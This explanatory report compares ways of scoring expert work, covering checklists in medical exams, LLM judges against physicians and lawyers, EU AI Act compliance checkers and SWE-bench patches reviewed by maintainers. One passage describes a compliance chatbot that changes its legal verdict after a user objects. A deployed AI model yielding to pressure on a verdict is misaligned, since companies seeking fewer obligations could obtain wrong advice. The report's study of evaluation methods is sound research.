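Other studies also weaken the general case against checklists. In one, examiners assessed 96 preclinical students at eight stations, using checklists for 39 students and a single global rating per station for the other 57. Because the groups were separate, completing a checklist couldn't influence the global rating. The two formats were equally reliable, and their scores correlated similarly with a multiple-choice test. This is evidence that a quick overall judgement can be as consistent as a detailed checklist, but a study of preclinical students can't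 show how the formats would compare for experts.

In a pooled analysis of 45 simulation studies, checklist scores and global ratings had an average correlation of 0.76, based on the 16 studies with suitable data. Agreement between raters was 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. Global ratings were more consistent from station to station, at 0.80 compared with 0.69 for checklists. Spearman's correction for rater disagreement would raise the correlation of 0.76 to about 0.96, which would mean the two formats measure almost the same thing. That figure is probably too high, because an examiner who completes both forms can carry the same mistake from one to the other.

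The average also covers a wide range of checklists. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* found a correlation of only 0.19 among 144 residents, using a checklist with poor reliability. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, by contrast, both formats distinguished levels of expertise among 45 physicians who performed heart scans. That checklist scored each item on a five-point scale instead of yes or no, which may have helped because examiners could record how well a physician did something.

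### Passing the checklist with a dangerous error

Checklist scores can correlate highly with clinicians' ratings and still produce serious false passes. In *Comparing the use of global rating scale with checklists*, Ma, Zalunardo and colleagues (2011) filmed 34 first-year residents inserting a central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein, on a simulator. Two trained evaluators scored every video with a ten-item checklist, a 21-item checklist and a global rating scale. Total scores on each checklist correlated at about 0.6 with the overall rating of ability.

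Of the 13 residents the evaluators judged not competent to do the procedure alone, 11 had scored at least 80% on both checklists. Five of those 11 had seriously breached sterile technique, which can cause infection. Four had let go of the guidewire, typically for about half a minute, and a loose wire can be lost inside the patient. The other two had made more than six attempts to insert the needle.

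The two checklists missed these errors for different reasons. The ten-item list has no item about keeping hold of the guidewire, so it underrepresents the construct. The 21-item list includes "Never let go of the guidewire" and "Maintain sterile technique", but it gives every item equal weight, so a resident who loses control of the wire and does everything else correctly still scores 20 out of 21, or 95%. Neither list counts the attempts.

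Raising the pass mark would be a poor remedy. With a pass mark of 90% on the ten-item list, six of the 13 incompetent residents would still pass and four of the 21 competent ones would fail. Requiring residents to pass every essential item (conjunctive scoring) would address the wire and sterility errors more directly. Ma and colleagues suggest adding safety items or giving critical items more weight.

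The evaluators' verdicts on competence are an imperfect reference standard. The verdicts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, while the evaluators' total checklist scores correlated at nearly 0.9. The evaluators also knew the checklists well, which may have influenced their overall judgements. Still, the 11 false passes rest on more than a vague impression, since the evaluators could name a dangerous error in each.

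Walzak, Bacchus and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnosing Technical Competence in Six Bedside Procedures*, found the same pattern in 218 videos of 47 residents. Here the raters agreed almost perfectly on who was competent, with kappas from 0.84 to 1.00. The checklists ranked performances well. Depending on the procedure, a randomly chosen competent performance had an 84% to 93% chance of scoring higher than an incompetent one. But the pass marks, set by standard methods, were too low to exclude incompetent residents. When raters explained why a performance was not competent, they most often cited clinically significant errors. Ma and Kevin McLaughlin worked on both studies, so the second adds less evidence than a replication by a separate group would.

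Checklists often omit safety steps. *Checklists for assessment and certification of clinical procedural skills omit essential competencies* reviewed how trainees' procedures are assessed and found that many checklists left out steps such as handwashing. Ma and colleagues put the share of checklists that didn't assess infection control and safety at 30–50%.

Practising doctors can show the opposite disagreement, failing a checklist but receiving high overall ratings. Hock, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Two Simulated Procedural Assessment Formats in Attending Emergency Physicians*, tested 17 fully qualified emergency physicians on simulators. Only one passed the checklist for inserting a central line, which allowed at most three missed items out of 29, but the average overall rating was 4.8 out of 5. Six passed the checklist for a lumbar puncture, and the average rating for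 that procedure was 4.9.

If the overall ratings are right, nearly all these checklist failures were false fails by experts who had skipped unimportant steps. But the raters may have been generous to colleagues they knew. Physicians with up to five years in practice also scored 12.8% higher on the central line checklist than those with more than ten years, though the groups contained only seven and five people. Hock and colleagues suggest that skills decay without practice and that older physicians had to learn newer techniques, such as ultrasound guidance, later in their careers. A low checklist score from an experienced doctor may reflect either good judgement or a forgotten step, and only a record of the missed steps can show which. The same doubt applies to the 1999 interviews.

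### Hospital measures and patient deaths

Patient outcomes offer a standard that doesn't depend on an examiner's opinion. American hospitals record how often they take certain recommended steps, such as giving aspirin to heart attack patients on arrival. In 2006 Elizabeth Bradley and colleagues compared these process measures with death rates at 962 hospitals. Together, the measures explained only about 6% of the variation in hospitals' 30-day death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24.

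Aspirin can save lives even though hospitals' use of it is only weakly related to their death rates. If nearly every hospital gives it to nearly every suitable patient, aspirin can't explain why some hospitals have more deaths than others. Deaths also depend on things the measures didn't record. A rule can therefore be right for every patient and still be a poor way to compare hospitals. The same could happen with chatbots if almost all of them learned to give the emergency number.

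### Automated scores when physicians use the same rubric

Researchers now compare LLM judges' scores for medical answers with physicians' scores. In most of these comparisons, both use the same rubric or categories, so high agreement shows that the judge applies the rubric much as a physician would, but not that the rubric measures whether an answer is adequate.

Agreement can be very good when the categories are clear. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, physicians and an LLM judge used the same four categories to classify a chatbot's answers to real patients' questions about their surgery. They agreed on 93.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.85. Overall, the judge did not rate the chatbot systematically higher or lower than the physicians did.

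Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, tested eight models as judges on five kinds of clinical reasoning task. The judges received the rubrics that physicians had used in earlier studies. The table compares how closely the physicians agreed with each other and how closely the best judge agreed with the physicians.

| Task | Physicians with each other | Best LLM judge with physicians |
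|---|---|---|
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| NEJM Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Published case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Grey Matters management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The right-hand column makes the models look better than they are because it lists the best model for each task, chosen after the results were known. On the landmark cases, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% and 30% of the time. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks, so a developer that chose a judge because it did well on emergency cases could get poor results on another task.

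Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller open model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. The model's agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points on every task, and on three tasks it matched or exceeded physicians' agreement with one another. Putting scored examples in the prompt, without training, gave inconsistent results.

They then used the trained judge in an experiment that raises doubts about the rubrics themselves. They gave GPT-5 only the opening of each case and scored its answers as before. With about 40 words of a case that normally runs to more than 1,000, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of the published case conferences, but put it first in only 12%. It earned at least 80% of the available points on four of five management questions after seeing a similarly short opening.

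Some openings may contain enough information for a good answer, particularly when a management question includes the key facts. But a rubric meant to measure reasoning from a full case should give much lower scores when most of the case is missing. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the rubrics may reward good guesses. Physicians' agreement with the judge couldn't have revealed this, because both applied those rubrics.

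In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), a study of 823 patient encounters, clinicians and models wrote their own rubrics. The study compared how different rubrics ranked ten AI-written clinical notes for the same case, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. In the first four experiments, the median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's rubric and a model's.

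In the last three experiments, the models' rubrics appeared to match the clinicians, with agreement of 0.42 to 0.46 against 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians. Most of the change came from a fall in the clinicians' agreement, while the rubrics improved by only 0.02 to 0.08. The notes had improved and become harder to rank, because their scores bunched near the maximum and small differences decided the order. An evaluator who saw only these three experiments might mistake the result for evidence that a model could replace the clinicians.

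### Automated scores against clinicians' own ratings

Ratings of broad qualities come closer to judgements of adequacy, though few studies ask clinicians for one overall judgement of an answer. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist, an ophthalmology resident and an LLM judge rated 640 answers to questions about eye problems. The figures below are kappas.

| Quality | Judge and ophthalmologist | Judge and resident | Ophthalmologist and resident |
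|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Empathy | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Completeness | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The judge agreed with the ophthalmologist more closely than the resident did on accuracy and empathy, but the resident agreed more closely on completeness. A judge can check a statement in the answer against information it already has, but to assess completeness it has to identify what is missing and determine whether this patient needed it. The reply about the father requires this kind of judgement.

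*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied completeness in more detail. Clinicians wrote 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and five models answered each one. The clinicians recorded what each of the 540 answers left out and how much harm each omission could do. They counted an answer as incomplete if its worst omission could do more than mild harm, and 34% of the answers were incomplete.

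DeLucia and colleagues tried three kinds of automated score, including a checklist of items specific to each question. They measured how often a score ranked a complete answer above an incomplete one, where guessing would give 50%. The checklist scored 50% or 51%, depending on the judge, and the best other method scored 56%. One judge, GPT-5 Mini, caught every incomplete answer with the checklist, but only because it marked nearly all answers incomplete.

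These checklists did very badly, but that doesn't show that checklists in general would. A model wrote the items, using physicians' rubrics for two similar HealthBench questions as examples. Items written by clinicians who knew the case might have done better. Inconsistency among the clinicians' ratings may also have lowered the figures.

Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer about pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge objected that the answer lacked advice about when to seek help and about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. These verdicts would count as agreement in a two-by-two table, but a developer who followed the judge's explanation would not address the clinician's concern.

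Disagreement among clinicians sometimes limits what a comparison with their ratings can show. In *DischargeBench* (2026), two physicians rated simulated conversations in which a chatbot explained hospital discharge instructions. Three LLM judges' rankings correlated with the physicians' at 0.28 to 0.29, but the physicians agreed with each other about as weakly. Most conversations scored 4 or 5 out of 5, so the raters agreed that the quality was high but not on which conversations were best.

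*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) assessed whether 50 answers showed appropriate uncertainty. Agreement between two independent clinicians had a kappa of 0.47, and all four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. A developer that relied on the judges could therefore report that a model is safer than that clinician would consider it. With only two clinicians, the study can't establish whether the stricter one was closer to the profession's usual standard.

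LLM judges are sometimes stricter than physicians. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, physicians gave scores about 7 points higher than LLM judges did using the same rubrics. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of rubric items as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A developer therefore has to measure whether a judge is too lenient or too strict on a given task before correcting its scores. *AI Consilium* (2026) also recommends validating a judge separately for each quality it scores, because agreement on factual completeness may not carry over to treatment safety.

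### How physicians' own answers score

Medical benchmarks can repeat Hodges and colleagues' test by scoring doctors' answers. *ClinConsensus* had physicians answer 285 of its cases and a separate group of physicians mark the answers against 30 items per case. The answers met an average of 10.19 items, or 34%. The 11 AI models in the main evaluation met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the items, even though GPT-5.1, the stricter marker, scored them.

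These results don't establish that the models gave better medical advice. A physician may reasonably leave out many of the 30 items, just as the experienced doctors left out questions in 1999. The items also count equally, whatever their clinical importance. The models did best on general items that recur across cases, such as disclaimers and clear communication, meeting 60.2% of them, but they met only 38.8% of the items about the clinical content of a particular case.

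The results also do not show that all of the physicians' omissions were wise. Most of the doctors in the answering and scoring pool were residents, and some may have written less than they would have told a patient. In *MedRealMM*, physicians who had ample time and could consult reference works wrote answers to 200 cases that scored higher than those of both the original online physicians and the strongest model. Low rubric scores may therefore partly reflect a lack of time rather than a lack of skill, so an evaluator who compares doctors with models needs to report how long the doctors had and what they were asked to write.

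## Rubric scores and lawyers' judgements in law

Two lawyers can reach opposite conclusions about the same dispute and both do good work if each argues the point well. A competent answer may therefore fail a rubric item such as "concludes that the contract is void". By contrast, if two physicians disagree about whether a patient needs an ambulance, at least one is wrong.

### Defensible alternative answers

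German examination law has dealt with this problem for decades. In 1991 the Federal Constitutional Court held that examiners who control entry to a profession must not mark a defensible solution as wrong if the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. Nagl explains that this protects the candidate's conclusion, but a weakly argued solution can still earn fewer points than a strong one. Examiners also may not deduct points again when a candidate's later reasoning follows from an early mistake they have already penalised.

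A fixed list of points works badly in such cases. Suppose an examiner gives four points for deciding whether a contract exists and six for deciding whether the seller broke it. One candidate argues persuasively that there was no contract, so she never reaches the second question. Her answer is flawless but scores only 40% if it is marked out of ten. Marking it out of four would give her 100% for much less work than the other candidates did. Nagl describes the same dilemma in general terms and concludes that the examiner has to write a separate marking path for the alternative solution and decide how many points it is worth.

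LLM judges may not recognise an alternative solution that the rubric doesn't list. Nagl describes a benchmark of German case solutions in which the judge disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the model answer. In a study of essays for the Thai bar examination, three examiners split over points that the grading regulations didn't settle. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, though it was also defensible. A developer who measured agreement with the majority would count this as a success. Nagl found no study that deliberately tested an automatic grader of legal answers on alternative solutions.

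The outcome of a case can't show which brief was better, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts. Yang and colleagues consider asking lawyers which of two briefs came from the winning side. A rating method could do well on this test by detecting which side had the law in its favour, and would lose marks for preferring an excellent brief written for a client with a hopeless case.

### Rubrics and pairwise choices in JudgmentBench

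For *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues instead created documents of different quality and checked whether lawyers could recover the intended order. They took 30 tasks from a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey, 14 about litigation and 16 about business transactions. One task is to write an email explaining what a company may not do between signing a deal and closing it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the documents, 50 for each task at each quality level. The prompt specified "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance.

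The 51 participating lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level. The lawyer then either scored all three with Harvey's rubric, which adds points for required content and can deduct them for errors, or chose the better document in each of the three possible pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

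| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level document | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The win rate is the share of individual comparisons in which the document from the higher level was preferred or scored higher, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Lawyers choosing between two documents went against the intended order a third of the time, even though the rank correlation for the same choices was almost perfect. Their win rate was 12.7 percentage points higher than the rubrics' (95% interval 6.7 to 18.6).

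The two measures differ because the rank correlation pools the lawyers' judgements of each task before calculating the order. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels for each task. If each of them independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, the majority would choose it about 93% of the time. The pooled choices did nearly as well, placing "excellent" above "intermediate" in 97% of tasks, "good" above "intermediate" in 93%, and "excellent" above "good" in 83%. Having only three levels also exaggerates differences in the correlation, because swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

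Pooling doesn't fix the rubric scores in the same way, because their average still measures only what the rubric's items cover. If a rubric has no item for nuance, its scores won't reflect nuance, however many lawyers apply it. Even after pooling, the rubric scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" in only 57% of tasks.

The rank correlation is relevant to a benchmark that collects many judgements of each task, because the benchmark can benefit from pooling them. For a law firm that asks one partner to choose between two drafts, the win rate is the relevant measure.

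### Length, ties and prompted quality

The higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and "excellent" documents were typically twice as long as "intermediate" ones. A program that always chose the longer document would therefore have matched the intended order far better than the lawyers did.

To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The "excellent" document in each pair stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new lower-level document that was longer than it. The "excellent" document won 70.3% of the original comparisons but only 43.7% of the new ones.

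Yang and colleagues divide the original advantage into a part associated with length, *L*, and a remainder, *Q*:

before the change: 0.5 + *Q* + *L* = 0.703

after the change: 0.5 + *Q* − *L* = 0.437

Solving these gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the original advantage over guessing. The estimate is imprecise, since the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

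The calculation assumes that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the change affected nothing else. The second assumption is doubtful because Claude may have filled the extra space with useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer some of the new documents. The lawyers also weren't simply responding to the number of extra words. In the original comparisons, they chose the higher level 64% of the time when the lengths were closest and 66% when they were furthest apart.

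When Yang and colleagues compared documents from different quality levels one rubric item at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. "Excellent" documents earned more points than "intermediate" ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%, so the items reflected the intended quality only slightly. Of 84 items examined more closely, from five rubrics, 80% concerned one of the six prompted qualities, mostly completeness. An item that awards points for mentioning a filing deadline can't show whether a memo also explains what happens if the client misses it.

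The test is also artificial because prompts set the quality of the documents. The word "excellent" in the prompt may have produced a recognisable style that lawyers could reward without following the legal argument. All six qualities rose and fell together, so Yang and colleagues also tried documents that were strong in some qualities and weak in others. Pairwise choices again did better than rubrics, with a win rate of 0.58 compared with 0.45. But GPT-5.4 made those judgements, so they don't show how lawyers would handle such trade-offs.

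### What the lawyers and the rubrics may have missed

Both methods may have measured the wrong thing. The intended order reflects the instructions in the prompt, which differ from what a client needs. An "intermediate" document by a strong model might contain everything necessary. If so, the ties between rubric items were often correct, and the lawyers preferred the longer documents for their polish. But if the "excellent" documents contained important analysis that the rubrics didn't cover, the rubrics underrepresented the construct. The study can't distinguish these explanations because nobody asked the lawyers whether a document was good enough to send.

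Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice recovered the intended order less often than those with up to three years, choosing the higher level in 55.7% of pairwise comparisons against 74.6%. The more experienced group may have been less impressed by length, or may have read less carefully. The groups contained only seven and three people respectively, so the difference could also be due to chance.

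GPT-5.4's rubric scores raise a further doubt about the intended order. Its average points for required content rose from 9.4 for "intermediate" documents to 10.3 for "excellent" ones, but average deductions rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the "excellent" documents had slightly lower totals. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 would have put "excellent" above "intermediate" in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing deductions made little difference for the lawyers' own scores. A longer document has more room for mistakes, and if the mistakes GPT-5.4 deducted points for were real, a careful lawyer might also prefer the shorter one. Someone would have to check those deductions before treating the model's low scores as errors.

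A more direct test would be to give lawyers drafts of equal length, some with a planted mistake such as a wrong filing deadline, and ask whether they would send each one to a client. Researchers could then see whether rubric scores or pairwise choices better predicted the lawyers' answers.

### The Polish appeal board examination

Lawyers and LLM judges struggled with the same rubrics in *JudgmentBench*, but in a Polish study, human examiners and an LLM judge reached opposite results using the same criteria. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three models in the 2025 examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a judgment in an invented case. The official committee and GPT-4o both marked the judgments, and GPT-4o had the committee's criteria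 and the correct legal analysis. The table gives the committee's points first and GPT-4o's second.

| Quality (maximum points) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logical reasoning (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
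| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| **Total (100)** | **37 / 88** | **30 / 90** | **8 / 85** |

To pass, a candidate needs at least 50 points and no "cardinal" error, meaning one serious enough to fail the judgment by itself. All three judgments scored below 50 and contained at least one cardinal error. GPT-4o gave them all high marks, and its scores spanned only five points, whereas the committee's spanned 29. The committee considered the judgment by Bielik, a small Polish model, little more than an outline.

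Most of the gap comes from the law and the facts. The committee found that the models cited provisions that don't exist, misapplied real ones, or only repeated those already named in the case description. GPT-4.1 discussed a legal problem that wasn't in the case. Karp and colleagues report that GPT-4o's feedback mostly missed these faults and focused on surface features. GPT-4o's marks for language were close to the committee's, at least for the two larger models. The committee members admitted that the judgments had looked convincing until they read them closely.

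The eight criteria that GPT-4o scored did not include the rule about cardinal errors, so a high total could hide a fatal mistake, as it did for the residents who let go of the guidewire. But adding the rule might not have changed the result, because a judge that awards 28 points out of 30 for invented or irrelevant provisions has probably failed to detect the error the rule is meant to catch. Nagl points out that nobody has tested whether defining cardinal errors in advance would have helped.

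Three judgments by weak candidates are too few to establish how LLM judges perform in general, and newer models may do better than GPT-4o. The study also doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have given a good judgment an even higher mark, because it didn't score any good ones. Karp and colleagues report that the committee faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case called for one. Both comments can't be right about the same case, although the mistake may be in the reporting. Such a mistake would not explain differences of 50 points or more.

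### Where rubrics improve agreement

The Polish criteria were broad enough to fit almost any judgment. Nagl's October 2026 survey of legal grading finds that a task-specific rubric improves agreement between LLM judges and human graders more than anything else. An LLM judge may be stricter when it has to look for a named provision than when it can award up to 30 points for the use of law in general.

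One of the studies behind this finding used GPT-5 to grade German students' answers in criminal and public law. It measured agreement with the human grades by weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. Giving GPT-5 both a sample solution and a grading scheme, rather than neither, raised agreement from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The grading scheme helped more than the sample solution. In a study of four American law school examinations, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's own rubric.

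Rubrics also help people grade more consistently. When German graders marked a mock examination without a points scheme, the grades for a script spread over 5.25 points on an 18-point scale. In a separate group that had a scheme, the spread was 2.94 points.

The benefit isn't universal, as the materials that improved GPT-5's agreement on the German examinations made GPT-5.1's worse. Many of the studies also compare the judge with a single professor, whose grades may be idiosyncratic. The correlation could be high even if the judge marked every script three points too generously. Nagl, who develops rubric-based judges, acknowledges that this work may influence his reading of the evidence. He also favours rubrics in examinations because candidates can challenge a mark when the examiner has written down what earned it. If the examiner only states a preference for another script, the candidate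 has nothing to challenge.

In *LP-Eval*, Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a rubric on a much smaller legal task. They asked models to read paragraphs from decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union and state the legal rule in each. Two people with legal training rated 100 of these statements in three steps. They checked whether each statement had the required parts, scored qualities such as conciseness and faithfulness to the source, and then gave an overall rating from 1 to 3. The open model GPT-OSS's agreement with the two raters was 0.91 and 0.93 when it followed the same steps, but fell to 0.85 when it gave only an overall rating.

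This supports working through the steps, but the high figures partly reflect how good the statements were. Most received high ratings, so a judge could often agree with the experts by rating generously. Two other models gave every statement the maximum, and Xu and colleagues excluded them from the detailed analysis. Their agreement measure, Gwet's AC1, is less prone than Cohen's kappa to fall when nearly all ratings are the same, so it is a reasonable choice here, but 0.91 isn't comparable with the kappas from medicine. The experts rated statements from well-established cases higher than those from recent ones, averaging 2.66 and 2.35. The ratings from GPT-OSS, which had written half of the statements it was judging, showed no significant difference.

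Lee, On and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence from Korea in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. They used software to turn court judgments into rubrics that list the issues each court considered. A grader records whether an answer raises each issue and reaches the court's conclusion on it. Two groups of licensed lawyers scored 44 answers this way and agreed closely, at 0.87, where 1 is perfect. The stronger LLM judges agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74. These LLM judges tended to be too lenient, often because they accepted a legal concept that was only similar to the right one.

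The Korean study avoided much of the problem of defensible alternative answers by excluding cases in which judges have discretion over the outcome, such as the length of a prison sentence. In the remaining cases, the rubric still treats the court's conclusion on each issue as correct, so a well-argued answer that reached a different conclusion would lose points, even though a higher court might later agree with that answer.

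### Checking compliance with the EU AI Act

Companies can also use paid or free legal rule checks to learn their obligations. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, and sets lighter requirements for others. Many websites now offer to tell a company which category its system falls into. Assessing compliance with the Act usually requires judgement, unlike checking that a lender's chatbot displays a prescribed sentence, because the answer depends on who uses the system, for what purpose, and which exceptions apply.

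Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 compliance checkers. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as model documentation. They compared the tools' features and coverage of 18 articles of the Act. They also ran six invented cases through the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. The cases ranged from software that reads employees' emotions at work, which the Act prohibits, to an ordinary spam filter.

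The tools were best at covering the articles that sort systems into categories. Ten of the 12 covered the list of prohibited practices, and ten covered the definition of high-risk systems. Only four or five covered each of the articles on what providers of high-risk systems must do about risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and security. A user can report in a questionnaire whether software ranks job applicants, but a few multiple-choice answers can't establish whether the company tested it properly. Half of the questionnaires also didn't establish whether the user was the system's provider or a business deploying it, although the Act gives the two different duties.

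Some verdicts differed from the law because a question left out a legal condition. One tool, the TÜV Risk Navigator, classified a system as prohibited as soon as the user selected "real-time biometric identification". The ban covers only remote identification in public places for law enforcement, so a private company could receive the wrong verdict. To continue, its employee would have to answer falsely that the system did none of the things listed. A competing tool included the missing conditions in its question.

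The chatbots could also change their verdicts when the facts stayed the same. Given the same prompt, one chatbot classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o and as high-risk when running on GPT-5. According to Tao and colleagues, high-risk was correct. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its verdict from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The new verdict was again better, but a chatbot that changes its verdict so easily might also accept a mistaken objection from a company that wants fewer obligations.

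Tao and colleagues don't report how often the tools were wrong. They didn't set a definitive legal answer for every report, because the right answer can depend on details that the invented cases left open, and they had no panel of lawyers assess the reports independently. The missing details also make it harder to interpret their finding that, on average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "if", because a lawyer with the same incomplete facts would hedge too. A careful lawyer would also tell the client which fact was missing and how it would change the advice, but the reports often lacked this information.

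## Passing tests and maintainers' reviews in software

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, which lawyers can't do with a brief. Software projects also collect expert verdicts as part of their ordinary work. An open-source project keeps its code in a public repository, where users report problems in posts called issues. Anyone can write a set of changes to the code, called a patch, and submit it as a pull request. The project's maintainers, the programmers responsible for the code, then review the patch. They can merge it into the project, ask for changes, or turn it down.

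A passing unit test shows that the code gave the expected result for the inputs in the test. A test might check that a bill-splitting function returns 25 for a bill of 100 and four people. Passing that test doesn't show what the function does with zero people, whether it slows down the rest of the program, or whether another programmer could understand it. Maintainers care about all three because they may have to look after the code for years.

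### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

The coding benchmark SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of issues that programmers had already fixed in 12 Python projects. A model receives an issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests that will check it. These tests come from the project itself, and the patch must make the failing ones pass without breaking those that already passed.

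Some of these tests were unfair. One issue in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, reported that the code ignored a setting called `copy`. The test required a warning with an exact wording that the maintainers agreed on later, in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks for such problems. Three developers labelled each task, and one serious objection was enough to discard it. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and the screening removed 68.3% in all. The final benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks.

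Most of the remaining tasks are small. The developers estimated that an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of them in under an hour (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Nearly half come from Django, a web framework. Even if the tests are good enough, a high score is therefore evidence mainly about small repairs to well-known Python projects.

### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

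In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published a comparison of these tests with maintainers' judgement. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, and the study covered 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For its main results, METR used the maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed the tests and counted every patch that failed them as rejected.

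The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally review pull requests, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. A survey of reviewers in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) suggests that such blinding matters. For a routine change that adds tests and has passed the project's automated checks, 79.5% said they were likely to accept a human's work without asking for more explanation, and 61.5% said the same of an AI's. METR's blinding was imperfect, because maintainers may have recognised an AI's style or remembered a patch from their own project.

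METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Many of the rejections were probably close decisions, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready. METR treats 68% as the human baseline and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. The models' test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

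METR reports that the gap between the test score and maintainers' acceptance averaged 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it. The average rates in the table follow from those two gaps and the 68% baseline.

| | Pass the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw** | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| **Adjusted for the human baseline** | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 points |

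On these averages, maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after this adjustment.

The adjustment is rough because the baseline comes from only 47 human patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so an acceptance rate of 34% could be adjusted to anything from 42% to 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers never accept an inadequate patch. If they accepted 10% of inadequate patches, the formula for estimating adequacy from a pass rate would give (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, instead of 50%.

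Maintainers sometimes merge inadequate patches. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Of 30 merged patches, 18 met the study's standard for a real improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Maintainers may judge readability well but still need measurements to tell whether a program runs faster.

### Style and function

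METR asked the maintainers for the main reason behind each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or contained bugs, which METR calls a failure of core functionality. Others fixed the problem but broke something else. The mildest category, code quality, covered patches that worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions.

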